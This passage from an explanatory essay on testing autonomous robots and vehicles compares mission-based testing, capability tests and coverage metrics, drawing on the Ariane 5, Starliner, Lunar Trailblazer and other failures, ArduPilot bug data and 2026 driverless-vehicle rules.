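Using the rule also requires knowing the share of each kind of encounter, which is hard to measure for rare kinds. An engineer who watched 998 encounters in the office and saw no gallery can't tell from this whether galleries make up one encounter in 1,000 there or none. She might get a better answer from the floor plan. For cars, Zhao and colleagues list estimating the profile among the open problems, along with how it changes as people build roads and dig them up. The same site can therefore count as a new mission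 a year later, for instance if the office moves its post room next to a gallery.

The assumption that each kind of cliff has the same failure rate on both missions can also be wrong. If robots approach wide stairwells head-on in the office but at 60 degrees from head-on in the school, they will fail at wide stairwells much more often in the school. The engineer could split wide stairwells by approach angle, but the more finely she divides the cliffs, the more likely some new kind is to have a very small share on the old mission, and so a very large ratio.

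If the old mission had no cliffs of a certain kind, the ratio for that kind has a zero denominator and the rule can't be applied. Suppose the school has a spiral staircase and the office had none. A million encounters without a failure in the office wouldn't show how often the robot falls down a spiral staircase. If spiral staircases make up 2 per cent of the school's cliffs, the engineer can say only that they add at most 0.02 to the failure rate there, which is what they would add if the robot failed at them every time.

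### Ariane 5's first flight

The Ariane 5 rocket first flew on 4 June 1996. It veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, destroying four research satellites worth more than $500 million, according to Furniss, a journalist at *Flight International*. Its inertial reference system, the unit that measures a rocket's orientation and movement, was almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. By Furniss's count, the unit had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches.

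The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a routine that aligned the unit before lift-off. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that ground staff could restart the countdown quickly if they stopped it in the last few seconds. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but its engineers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

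The routine calculated a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, then converted it into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Engineers had earlier found seven variables whose conversion might overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values small enough. This was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number overflowed about 37 seconds into the sequence.

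The specification required the unit to shut down after any such error. The backup, which ran identical software, had already shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

If the 57 clean launches were independent, they would support only a claim that the unit fails on fewer than about 5 per cent of Ariane 4 flights. More Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the problem on Ariane 5. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that the variable could not reach the limit on an Ariane 4 trajectory, so the condition that caused the failure had an old share of zero under the transfer rule.

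The engineers had two good opportunities to find the fault on the ground. The supplier rigorously tested the unit under environmental conditions beyond those expected on Ariane 5. But the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on it. Later, engineers simulated many complete Ariane 5 flights with much real equipment, but used software models in place of the two reference units. They had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because they considered them already fully qualified. The project manager for the lost satellites told Furniss that management had refused to approve a system test of the reused equipment.

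Supporters of mission testing can cite the Ariane 501 failure. The Inquiry Board says that feeding the real unit simulated signals for the planned flight would have exposed the fault, and a simulation after the accident did reproduce it. Because the overflow resulted from the trajectory rather than chance, one such test would have revealed more about the fault than any number of flights on the old rocket. The board recommends complete simulations before any mission, with as much real equipment as is feasible. In its press release *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency accepts that the equipment and system tests "were not sufficiently representative".

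Opponents of verifying within a representative mission can cite the Ariane 501 failure just as easily as supporters can. Ariane 4's launches were as realistic as a test can be, and people trusted the inertial reference unit because of them. If the unit's specification had stated the highest horizontal velocity it could handle, an engineer could have compared that figure with the planned trajectory and found the problem on paper. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board thinks such a statement of limits, which is the assumption half of an assume-guarantee contract, should be mandatory for every mission-critical device. The board also wants engineers to check the range of values every variable can take and to extend test coverage where necessary, which testers who look for failure boundaries would support. ESA promised to check that tests cover the conditions in which the unit flies.

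On balance, the accident supports testing on the new mission a little more than it supports the alternatives. The engineers had considered the variable and reasoned wrongly about it, so they might not have written the right limit into a contract. A simulated flight would have found the error even if nobody suspected it. However, the engineers knew Ariane 5's trajectory before the launch, whereas they wouldn't know the route of a robot that picks its own. A simulation that found no errors would also have covered only trajectories like the planned one, and the maker of the next rocket would have inherited the same unstated limit. The accident is strongest as evidence against treating success on one mission as a property of the equipment, which neither side should defend.

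### Which tests remove the most failures?

The tests described so far only measure the robot. Engineers also test to find and repair faults, and they disagree about which tests most reduce failures in use.

Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, compare operational testing with debug testing. In operational testing, the tester draws cases at random from the operational profile, which a representative mission is meant to approximate. In debug testing, the tester looks for cases that seem likely to fail or that fill a gap in coverage. Debug testing may find more faults for the same effort, as most testers believe, but finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a system much safer.

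The best-known evidence for this is Edward Adams's study of how often individual faults in IBM's large software systems caused failures. He found many faults that would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini put these at about a third of the faults in his data, while Zhao and colleagues give over 60 per cent. The argument holds even at the lower figure. Removing 100 such faults prevents only one failure every 50 years on a given machine, whereas removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten over the same period.

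Adams's figures describe mainframe software from decades ago, and nobody has shown that robots have a similar mix of faults. Better data are scarce. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, notes that Adams's paper is one of the few to record how much people used the software. IBM had this information because it charged customers by use. Without it, researchers can count faults but can't tell how often each would occur.

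Littlewood and Strigini explain that, with such a mix of faults, testers tend to find the ones that cause frequent failures early. Later faults take longer to find, and repairing them improves reliability less. In one military command system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from about 289 units after the 40th failure to about 1,054 after the 130th. That was less than a fourfold improvement, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

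At that stage a tester may be tempted to go looking for the remaining faults. Frankl and colleagues use a simple model to work out when this pays. A failure region is a set of inputs that cause failures and that a single repair removes. Suppose a program has one such region. Each operational test hits it with probability q, and each debug test hits it with probability d. If every hit leads to a perfect repair, the expected failure rate after T tests is

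q(1 − q)ᵀ for operational testing and q(1 − d)ᵀ for debug testing.

So debug testing is better if d is greater than q, which means that the tester is good at guessing where the fault is. If the tests differ in cost, she should multiply each probability by the number of tests of that kind she can afford. When the probabilities are small, a debug test that is twice as likely to find the fault but costs three times as much is the worse choice.

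With several failure regions, the expected failure rate is the sum of such terms. If debug testers are good at finding many faults that hardly ever matter but poor at finding the one that does, they will repair one fault after another while the failure rate barely changes. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare".

One of their numerical examples shows that success at finding failures can be misleading. A program has one large failure region, with a failure rate of 0.01, and five small ones, with a rate of 0.001 each. The testers can run only six tests and want to reduce the total rate from 0.015 to 0.01 or less. The debug tester runs one test on each of six parts of the program, with a 50 per cent chance of catching each small region and a 1 per cent chance of catching the large one. She has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one fault, against about 9 per cent for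 the operational tester. Yet she has only a 4.1 per cent chance of reaching the target, against 5.8 per cent for him. This is because all six of his tests could hit the large region, but only one of hers could.

Both chances are very low, and Frankl and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat contrived. In another version, the debug tester has a 70 per cent chance of catching each small region and reaches the target 17.6 per cent of the time. Which method is better therefore depends on facts about the faults that the testers don't know until they have found the faults.

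Zhao and colleagues apply the same model to self-driving cars. They compare driving many miles, which samples situations as they occur, with dividing a fixed number of tests equally among kinds of scenario. Suppose all the failures fall within one kind, and a test of that kind is equally likely to reveal the fault under either method. Then the method that runs more tests of that kind is more likely to find the fault. With 100 kinds, each gets 1 per cent of the scenario tests, so driving miles tests the faulty kind five times as often if it makes up 5 per cent of real driving, but only a tenth as often if it makes up 0.1 per cent. Neither method is always better, which may help to explain why random testing did so well against situation coverage in experiments with simulated cars.

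The number of tests also matters. Suppose each of the toy robot's three kinds of cliff has one fault, which an engineer can repair completely after one fall. She can draw test encounters from the office's profile or divide them equally among the three kinds. These are the expected failure rates for each choice.

| Tests before delivery | Failure rate left in the office | Failure rate left in the school |
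|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0022 | 0.028 |
| 999 from the office's profile | 0.00096 | 0.016 |
| 333 of each kind | 0.00070 | 0.00050 |
| 3,000 from the office's profile | 0.00023 | 0.0069 |
| 1,000 of each kind | 0.00036 | 0.00026 |

For the office, equal shares are better at first because they quickly find the faults at landings and galleries. After about 1,700 tests, the office's own profile is better, because most of what remains is the rare fault at wide stairwells and equal shares put only a third of the tests there. The engineer wouldn't know when to switch, since that depends on the faults she hasn't found yet.

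For the school, equal shares are far better throughout. After 999 tests, the failure rate is about a thirtieth of what it is after testing on the office's profile. If the owner will only use the robot in one office, testing on that office's profile is a reasonable way to improve the robot and also gives the owner a failure rate. A manufacturer that doesn't know where the robot will go has a much stronger reason to test the kinds separately, though it then needs a profile for each building before it can quote a failure rate there.

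These models assume that testers notice every failure and that repairs never introduce new faults. Frankl and colleagues mention preliminary results suggesting that debug testing, even where it does better on average, may vary more in its results and so leave more programs with unacceptably high failure rates. Their measure counts how often failures happen but ignores how bad they are. If a robot bumps into a chair once a week and falls down the stairs once in ten years, nearly all of its failures happen at the chair, so operational testing would lead the engineer there first. Frankl and colleagues suggest analysing failures of each severity separately. For the robot, that would mean estimating a rate for falls alone, which takes far more encounters.

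## Whether failures come from single behaviours or from their combination

In one kind of combined failure, the toy robot has two separate faults. Suppose its cliff sensor has come loose and its map leaves out a stairwell. The robot falls only because it has both faults, since a working sensor would make it stop at the edge and a correct map would keep it away from the stairwell. But an engineer will find the loose sensor in a minute by running the robot at an edge on a test rig.

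Even when the sensor and the map are fine and cliff avoidance and navigation both work as designed, the robot may get stuck turning back and forth in front of a stairwell. An engineer who tests either behaviour alone won't see the problem unless she already suspects what the other will do.

Only the endless turning is a reason to test the behaviours together. Investigators may blame a combination of behaviours in either kind of case, so it helps to ask whether a cheaper test of a single behaviour would have shown the fault in each accident.

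### Starliner's clock

On 20 December 2019, Boeing launched its Starliner capsule towards the International Space Station without a crew, but the capsule missed the engine firing that should have put it into a stable orbit. Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* reports the explanation of John Mulholland, who ran the programme at Boeing. The capsule set its clock from the rocket's computer. It should have read the time during the final countdown, but a coding error made it read a time from hours before launch. After separation, the software therefore treated the engine firing as long past and skipped it. Controllers sent the commands by hand, but by then the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the station.

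Boeing's engineers had tested the software one segment of the mission at a time, because a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours. They had simulated the launch with United Launch Alliance, which supplied the rocket, but ended the simulation when the capsule separated. The engine firing was due about half an hour after lift-off. Mulholland says running the test "a number of minutes longer" would have exposed the fault.

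This case strongly supports testing whole missions. But if a few more minutes of simulation would have exposed the fault, the clock must already have been wrong when the simulation stopped, and an engineer could have found the error by comparing its reading with the correct time. Nobody did, because the team hadn't recognised how much depended on the clock. A longer run would have revealed the problem even without that knowledge, because a missed engine firing is hard to overlook.

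Starliner also had a fault that a longer run might not have caught. After the trouble with the clock, engineers searched the rest of the software and found that the service module, which carries the main thrusters, might hit the crew's capsule after the two separated for re-entry. The module's controller needs one table of thrusters before separation and another afterwards, but the software had only the first. Engineers had tested this phase with an emulator in place of the controller, because the real one was in New Mexico for thruster firings, and the emulator had the wrong table too. A simulation of the entire mission with the same emulator would have missed the fault. Engineers exposed it during the flight by testing one manoeuvre with the real controller, and they sent up a correction before re-entry.

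The capsule also had trouble locking onto NASA's relay satellites 37 times in two days, all but once over northern Europe and Russia. This delayed the commands for the engine firing, and the delay and the wrong clock together made matters worse. NASA attributed the communications trouble to radio interference, which a ground simulation would have included only if somebody had thought to add it.

The investigators made 80 recommendations. According to NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020), 21 of them concern testing and simulation, including an end-to-end test before every flight. Before the first crewed flight, astronauts rehearsed the mission from launch to landing in a simulator that ran the flight software, and NASA said the rehearsal went well. During the flight in 2024, the spacecraft temporarily lost control before docking, and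 NASA (2026) later gave the incident its most serious classification. A simulated rehearsal can cover the whole mission and still leave out the physical behaviour of the equipment, which it replaces with a model.

### When every part does its job

Alice, a converted Ford van, was the California Institute of Technology's entry in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013) describe a defect that first appeared at the competition, after more than 300 miles of test driving. In a qualifying round, Alice had to turn left while merging into traffic. It got stuck at the corner of a sharp turn, stuttering in the middle of the intersection, and almost caused a collision.

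Three parts of the van's software were involved. The planner drew a path with a sharp left turn. The steering controller limited how quickly the wheels could turn at low speed, to protect the steering mechanism, so Alice couldn't follow the path closely and drifted off it. The obstacle-avoidance software slowed the van whenever it strayed too far from its path, so Alice repeatedly slowed down, tried to pull away and drifted off again.

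As with the toy robot's endless turning, each part did roughly what its designers intended. The steering controller protected the steering, and the obstacle avoidance slowed the van when it left its path, so each would have passed a sensible test of its own.

Three hundred miles without the defect also does not rule it out. If the defect is equally likely to appear on any mile, that record shows with 95 per cent confidence only that it appears less than about once every 100 miles. A defect that appeared once every 300 miles on average would have about a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in those 300 miles. The turns in the test miles were probably not a random sample of those Alice would face at the competition.

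More driving would have been a slow way to find the problem. A tester who varied the sharpness of the turn together with the van's starting speed could have found it in an afternoon, provided the planner, the steering and the obstacle avoidance were all running. An assume-guarantee contract might also have worked. The steering controller depended on the path not bending too sharply for the van's speed, but nothing in the planner guaranteed this. Researchers later worked out which planned paths the van could follow safely, which is the information such a contract needs.

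NASA's Remote Agent is a harder case, because testing everything together didn't reveal the fault. Remote Agent was software that planned a spacecraft's activities and carried them out without step-by-step commands from the ground. It controlled the probe Deep Space 1 for short periods in May 1999. Engineers had rehearsed the planned scenarios and variations on them on the ground, but on the second day of the experiment the software failed to shut off the probe's ion engine on time.

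Two processes in the software deadlocked, each waiting for the other. One had checked whether it needed to wait, but the other changed the condition it had checked just before it began waiting. The programmers should have protected those few steps from interruption. This timing did not occur in the ground tests, so engineers saw many scenarios succeed with the faulty code in place.

Another rehearsal would have exposed the error only if the two processes had happened to run in the wrong order. A model checker is a program that works through every order in which the processes' steps could occur, so it doesn't depend on luck. NASA researchers had used one on part of Remote Agent in 1997 and found five errors. One was very like the error that later appeared in flight, which was in a part of the software they hadn't modelled.

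Simulations also vary from run to run. In *Automated Testing of Robotic and Cyberphysical Systems*, Afzal (2021) ran 16 test scenarios 20 times each on a simulated mobile robot and found that the results were often not repeatable. So a single successful mission may not even be good evidence that the same mission would succeed again.

### Lunar Trailblazer, 2025

NASA lost contact with Lunar Trailblazer, a $72 million mission to map the water on the moon, the day after its launch on 26 February 2025 (NPR, *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch*, 2026). NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025), whose findings NPR obtained through a freedom-of-information request, concludes that the operators could have recovered from any one of the spacecraft's faults if they'd had enough time, but not from the combination.

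In the worst fault, the solar panels pointed directly away from the sun. Before launch, engineers at Lockheed Martin, which built the spacecraft, had commanded the panels to move and confirmed that a positive angle turned each one clockwise, as the interface document required. But the people who wrote the flight commands had defined the axes the other way round, so they expected a positive angle to turn the panels anticlockwise. Somebody recorded that the two panels rotated in opposite directions, but engineers closed the query with a note that the flight software would account for it.

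The motors matched their document, so testing them alone could not reveal the mistake. Engineers needed to run the final flight software with the real panels and watch which way the panels turned. The project had listed a test of the panels' pointing among those that could not be cut, but never ran it in full. It also failed to notice that testing without the final software and flight commands departed from "test like you fly", and never listed the gap as a risk. Shortly before shipping the spacecraft, engineers loaded a new safe-mode configuration and ran a shortened version of the launch, but they could no longer move the panels, so this more mission-like test was less informative than a simple test of the panels' movement would have been.

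The other faults were more mixed. A protection system meant to respond to excessive voltage was triggered by normal conditions because its threshold was too low. A specialist had worked out the correct value, but it never reached the software. Checking that one setting against the specialist's figure could have revealed the mistake.

The protection system's response also had a bug. It should have stopped the commands that were already running to put the spacecraft into its safe mode. Instead, both sets ran at once, each commanding the solar panels to move, and the flight computer rebooted. This failure did come from a combination of behaviours, and NASA found that engineers had never examined how the command sequences would affect the spacecraft when they ran simultaneously.

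After that, each problem made the next one harder to solve. The operators turned the panels towards the sun but didn't save the change in memory that survives a reset, so the panels turned away again at every reset. The radio also restarted with the wrong settings, and for about four hours the operators could see the spacecraft's signal but couldn't send it the corrections they had prepared. When the radio restarted correctly, the spacecraft ran out of power within five minutes.

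A rehearsal that began with a false voltage alarm, using the final software and real panels, might well have shown much of this. The team had planned four operations rehearsals, but they weren't detailed enough to prepare it for problems that accumulated this way. NASA concludes that projects which buy hardware and software need enough time to test the parts together, since the vendors' own tests reveal little about the whole system.

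That seems right, but the accident only modestly supports testing in full missions. One short test of the panels would probably have removed one of the main faults and given the operators far more time to deal with the rest. More testing also wouldn't have helped with problems that engineers had already found but run out of time to fix. On the ground, they had four reports of problems related to power supply resets, and two of these problems recurred in flight.

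### What the bug counts show

Famous accidents can show that some faults arise from combining behaviours, but not how common those faults are. To find that out, researchers have to count faults, including unremarkable ones.

Richard Kuhn and his colleagues at NIST counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each fault in several kinds of software. Of 109 medical device failures described in enough detail to tell, about two thirds needed only one condition, and 97 per cent needed no more than two. In a web browser, one condition was enough for under a third of the faults, and one or two were enough for about three quarters. A few needed as many as six. Results like these are why testers use covering arrays.

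These counts don't settle the dispute about missions, because they count conditions rather than behaviours. A slippery floor and a high speed are two conditions, but an engineer can test both on a rig with only cliff avoidance running. The toy robot's endless turning might need only one unusual condition, a waypoint beyond a stairwell, but it takes two behaviours to produce it. The counts suggest that testers can often find faults by varying a few conditions at once, but they are much weaker evidence of how much of the robot has to be running at the time.

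Data from robots are more relevant. Afzal, Timperley and their colleagues examined 228 bugs that developers had fixed in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones, planes and ground vehicles. They read the fixes, ran some of the faulty versions and identified the conditions required to trigger each bug. A bug could require more than one condition.

| What the bug needed | Number of bugs | Share of the 228 |
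|---|---|---|
| Physical hardware | 10 | 4% |
| Events happening at the same time | 13 | 6% |
| Particular surroundings, such as wind | 22 | 10% |
| A particular configuration of the software | 81 | 36% |

The low figure for simultaneous events surprised the researchers. Most of the bugs were also fairly ordinary in other ways. Developers fixed 183 of them by changing a single file, and 184 appeared in normal operation rather than in phases such as start-up or recovery from a failure. Only seven needed more than one type of input, such as a command from the ground together with movements of a radio controller.

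If only 6 per cent of bugs need simultaneous events, it at first seems hard to justify testing whole missions, such as flying a drone for an hour to see whether events coincide.

One answer is that the researchers counted types of input, not behaviours. A preprogrammed mission counts as one type of input even if it makes the drone take off, fly to three waypoints and land. A bug that appears only when the drone lands after a particular manoeuvre could therefore count as needing a single type of input and no simultaneous events. Events in sequence can interact just as badly as simultaneous ones. For example, a robot that comes off a ramp with a loose track may then fail on the stairs.

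Another answer is that testing whole missions need not be expensive, even if it may be an inefficient way to find simple bugs. Only ten of the bugs needed physical hardware, so testers could look for most of the others in a fairly crude simulator. A simulated mission is much cheaper than a real one, and testers can run many at once. One group in the survey *Before Autonomy Takes Control* tested complex missions in a stripped-down simulation that sometimes ran faster than real time.

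The 81 bugs that depended on configuration are the best evidence here for covering situations systematically. Flying a thousand realistic missions with the same settings will miss any bug that appears only with other settings, and so will checking every behaviour separately with those same settings.

The kinds of tests robot developers run might show where they expect to find failures. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* considered 247 papers on testing robots, but only 26 were mainly about the level at which testing takes place. These included seven on integration tests, which check whether components work together, and three on unit tests of small pieces of code. Four dealt with end-to-end tests and six with acceptance tests, both of which use the whole robot.

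The survey concludes that whole-system testing dominates the literature, and warns that such testing makes faults hard to locate. But it counted ten papers on whole systems and ten on smaller parts, which hardly shows dominance. The large number of papers on simulation and field tests, which usually involve a complete robot, supports the conclusion better. However, the survey counted papers rather than tests, and a company that runs ten thousand unit tests every night has little reason to publish a paper about them. The counts also don't show which tests found the most faults.

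### Why accidents and bug lists disagree

Three of the four accidents involved either at least one fault that appeared only when parts of the software acted together, or two faults that might count as such if the solar panels' axes are included. Bugs that needed simultaneous events were rare in the ArduPilot data. Both findings can be accurate because testing changes the mix of faults that remain.

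Suppose a new robot has 200 faults, of which 180 can be found by testing one behaviour at a time and 20 appear only when behaviours act together. An engineer tests every behaviour separately and finds and fixes 95 per cent of the 180, leaving nine. The robot now has 29 faults, and 20 of them, or 69 per cent, come from combinations. Someone who studied the robot's accidents would therefore conclude that combinations are the main problem, even though they would seem hardly to matter from the engineer's list of repairs.

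Famous accidents come from faults that testing missed, so they tend to make combinations look more common among all faults than they are. This bias is stronger for spacecraft, because engineers design them to survive many single faults. When a spacecraft recovers from one fault, there is no lost mission to investigate, so the losses that reach a review board are more likely to involve several. Timothy Cook, who managed an earlier satellite that failed after trouble with its solar panels, told NPR that "it's usually more than one thing" that brings down a complicated system. He may be right about lost missions, but his remark doesn't necessarily apply to most faults.

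Lists of bugs are probably biased in the other direction. ArduPilot's records contain only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed, and Afzal acknowledges that simple bugs may be easier for users to report and developers to repair. A deadlock like Remote Agent's might stop a drone once and not recur when anyone tries to reproduce it. The records also often don't show whether people found a bug in flight or in simulation. Afzal adds that ArduPilot has a relatively simple control loop and that more complex robots may have bugs that are harder to reproduce. As with the faults in IBM's software, counting the bugs doesn't show how often each would cause a failure.

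Neither kind of evidence gives a share of failures that an engineer could apply to her own robot, but she doesn't need one if she knows how well she has tested each behaviour. Suppose each of the imaginary robot's faults has a 1 per cent chance of showing up on any given mission. If the engineer starts with missions, the first will reveal two faults on average, 1.8 of which she could have found more cheaply by testing one behaviour. If she tests the behaviours separately beforehand, the first mission will reveal only 0.29 faults on average, 0.2 of which no isolated test would have found. She therefore needs missions most after she has tested the behaviours separately, even though each mission then reveals fewer faults.

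An engineer may not need very long tests to find these failures. Triggering Alice's defect required a sharp turn and three pieces of software, and exposing the problem with Lunar Trailblazer's panels required moving them once under the final flight commands. An engineer who had thought of either combination could have tested it without running the rest of the mission. The reason to run the whole mission is that it may expose combinations she has not thought of.

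## How testers combine missions, capability tests and coverage

An engineer has good reason to use all three kinds of test, because each makes up for a weakness in the others. The mission shows which behaviours and conditions matter to the owner. Short tests of a single behaviour across those conditions show where it fails and why. Whole missions then show whether the behaviours still work together.

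For example, the toy robot crosses polished boards on its morning round while its battery runs down. So the engineer knows to test it on her rig with a slippery floor and a weak battery, at many more angles than the round includes.

### The Pentagon's test process

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) sets out a detailed official version of this approach for government test teams. Its premise is that no single method can produce enough evidence to justify trusting an autonomous system.

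Test teams break down both the mission and the system. From the mission they work out which decisions the system must make and under what conditions, what it has to know to make them, and how to judge whether a decision was good. They divide the system into components, such as a camera and the software that finds targets in its images. They test components first, then groups of components, then the whole vehicle, and finally teams of vehicles.

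At each stage, the team runs a large batch of cheap tests, usually simulations, to find out where the component succeeds and fails. It then runs a few realistic, expensive tests on the most informative cases. The Department of Defense reasons that a test adds little evidence if the tester already knows that the system will fail or easily succeed. If the realistic results match those from the batch, the team adds components or widens the conditions and starts another cycle. If they don't match, the simulation is probably wrong, so the team fixes it and runs the batch again.

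In simulation, the toy robot starts to fall when it approaches an edge at about 52 degrees from head-on. The engineer could now drive the real robot at an edge at angles between 48 and 56 degrees. If it fell at 48, she would suspect that the simulated floor had too much grip.

Testers need both kinds of test because simulations cover many cases only by simplifying them, while the most accurate tests are too slow to cover many. The Department of Defense estimates that weather, terrain, other traffic, enemies and teammates could easily combine in billions or trillions of ways, and suggests that fast simulations can examine trillions of scenarios. But if each simulation took one second to run, a trillion of them would take 10,000 computers more than three years.

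Dropping cases that look easy is risky because several of the autopilots that Li and colleagues tested passed hard cases but failed easier ones. If a simulation missed such failures, only realistic tests of easy cases could reveal them.

A test team can also rely on weaker evidence about the autonomy if the vehicle carries a runtime monitor, a separate program that steps in when the main software is about to do something unsafe. But the team then has to verify the monitor.

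### Certifying one task at a time

Under task-based certification, testers approve a system for particular tasks as it becomes able to do them, much as a trainee earns qualifications one by one. They divide a task that matters to the mission into smaller ones, choose measures such as accuracy, time and safety, and run the system through realistic scenarios. They can approve the system for some tasks before it meets every written requirement, and withhold approval for any task without enough evidence.

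The toy robot might first be certified to carry post on floors with straight-edged stairwells. Its owner could use it there while the engineer kept improving its behaviour at curved galleries. A certificate of this kind is more useful to a buyer than a list of scores for separate skills, and more flexible than approval for one fixed morning round.

However, the comparison with a trainee can mislead. Someone who has learned to carry post around an office can do it in a school on the first day. The robot in the earlier example, doing the same task in both places, was nearly 13 times as likely to fall at a cliff in the school as in the office. The certificate therefore has to state the conditions as well as the task, rather like a contract with assumptions. The Department of Defense also concedes that judging how well a system has done a task can be subjective, especially when the task involves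 complex decisions.

### What whole missions add, and what happens when they change

Mission-based tests come at the end of the Pentagon's process, as a final check that the system is effective and suitable. In these tests, the system works alongside crewed and uncrewed vehicles in a realistic operation and faces several threats at once, because threats may affect it differently in combination than alone. Commanders should decide how they will use the system early enough for designers to build it accordingly, though the Pentagon admits that this is hard when the technology is developing quickly.

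The Department makes conflicting claims about how much these tests cover. It says in its chapter on mission-based testing that they ensure reliable performance across operational contexts, but it says in its account of the whole process that operational tests cannot examine large numbers of circumstances. The second claim is much easier to defend, and it is the reason for running the cheaper tests first.

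Missions also change after testing ends. The GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, was meant for stationary targets such as buildings, but crews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. An autonomous system has no crew to work out new techniques, so testers have to find out whether the system can handle such changes. An aircraft that navigates by satellite might have to fly where an enemy is jamming the signal, or a vehicle trained on American roads might have to drive on the left in Britain.

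The Department of Defense warns that commanders might send a system on a mission it can't handle, or leave it behind when it would have done well. When discussing changing missions, the Department recommends six methods, including deliberate attempts to make the system fail and further testing after delivery. Omitting mission-based testing from this list is sensible, because success on the old mission may reveal little about the new one.

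### Cars have a domain instead of a mission

A carmaker can't write down the mission of a self-driving car, because the passenger decides where to go. The carmaker instead specifies an operational design domain, such as motorways in daylight, and has to show that the car drives safely on any trip within it. Testers need a set of scenarios that represents this domain, and they often collect it by recording real traffic.

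De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, ask whether the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the domain and, separately, whether they cover all relevant aspects of the recordings. These questions are easy to confuse. If nobody recorded any driving in fog, the scenarios may describe everything in the recordings and still leave out part of the domain. If the recordings contain cars reversing but the analysts have no category for reversing, the scenarios leave out something that was recorded.

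For the first question, analysts choose a set of scenario categories, such as "another car cuts in", and a set of tags that describe the domain, such as "lorry" or "rain". Let N(L, C) be the number of collected scenarios in category C with tag L. If the analysts want at least n examples of every combination, the coverage is

the sum, over all tags L and categories C, of min(n, N(L, C)), divided by n × (number of tags) × (number of categories).

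The minimum stops a common combination from making up for a rare one. Suppose the toy robot's owner records its encounters with two categories of cliff on two kinds of floor, and the four combinations occur 500, 40, 10 and 3 times. With n = 10, the coverage is (10 + 10 + 10 + 3)/40 = 82.5 per cent. Another thousand encounters with the most common combination would not change the coverage.

The simplest measure for the second question is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. De Gelder and colleagues applied both measures to drone recordings of more than 40,000 kilometres of driving on German motorways. They used ten categories and 18 tags for the types, positions and movements of the surrounding vehicles. Every combination of tag and category occurred at least ten times, so coverage was 100 per cent for n = 10, but only about 75 per cent of the recorded moments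 belonged to any category.

In the remaining quarter, the car either had no other vehicle near it or had none doing anything on the list. De Gelder and colleagues note that adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise the figure to 100 per cent. The second question can therefore expose a gap in a list of scenarios, but analysts could easily hide the gap by adding a category broad enough to cover anything. The perfect score on the first question depended on the tags, which didn't include weather.

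### The rules in 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads to show that a car drives at least as well as a competent human. These methods complement one another much as the Pentagon's do. Simulation can cover many scenarios, a track lets testers repeat a dangerous one with a real car, and a public road exposes the car to situations the testers didn't think of.

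The forum did not set a fixed list of tests that every car must pass. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that, when the forum considered the drafts in March, one of the officials who had led the work explained that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a reasoned argument from mixed evidence, like the one Sparrow and colleagues propose. It lets the manufacturer choose tests that suit the car, but also argue that its own choice was good enough, so much depends on how closely the authorities check.

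The rules aren't fully in place. UN News expected them to take effect about a month after the vote, but the secretary of the working party behind them told AFP that he expected January 2027, according to CTV News. Many countries, including Japan and Britain, will then accept one another's approvals. The United States, China and Canada voted for the same rules under a different agreement, which doesn't provide for mutual acceptance. Each of those three countries decides how much to take into national law, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. In September the working party was still reviewing a document on how to interpret the rules, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

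The European Union has more specific tests for valet parking, in which a car drives itself from a drop-off point to a parking space and back. Since 2022 manufacturers have been able to sell driverless vehicles in the EU for certain purposes, with a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type. The European Commission added these tests in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) to lift the limit for valet parking.

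These tests combine a short mission with a list of situations. The car must complete a trip in each direction. Testers also place an obstacle in its path in up to eight positions, including behind a curve, near the top of a downward ramp and behind a curve on a ramp. The manufacturer selects and adapts the scenarios to suit the domain, and the approval authority can add others from within that domain. Testers may run the steps one after another without ending the trip, so a car may have to brake for an obstacle, carry on, and then give way to another car.

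The obstacle in the parking test is the "smallest relevant object", which the European Commission defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies its size, so a car that detects adults but misses toddlers could pass this test with an adult-sized dummy. However, the car must also avoid all collisions with people in its path, and the authority sets the pass criteria, so a careful official could still insist on a smaller dummy.

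### Testing rare cases more often than they occur

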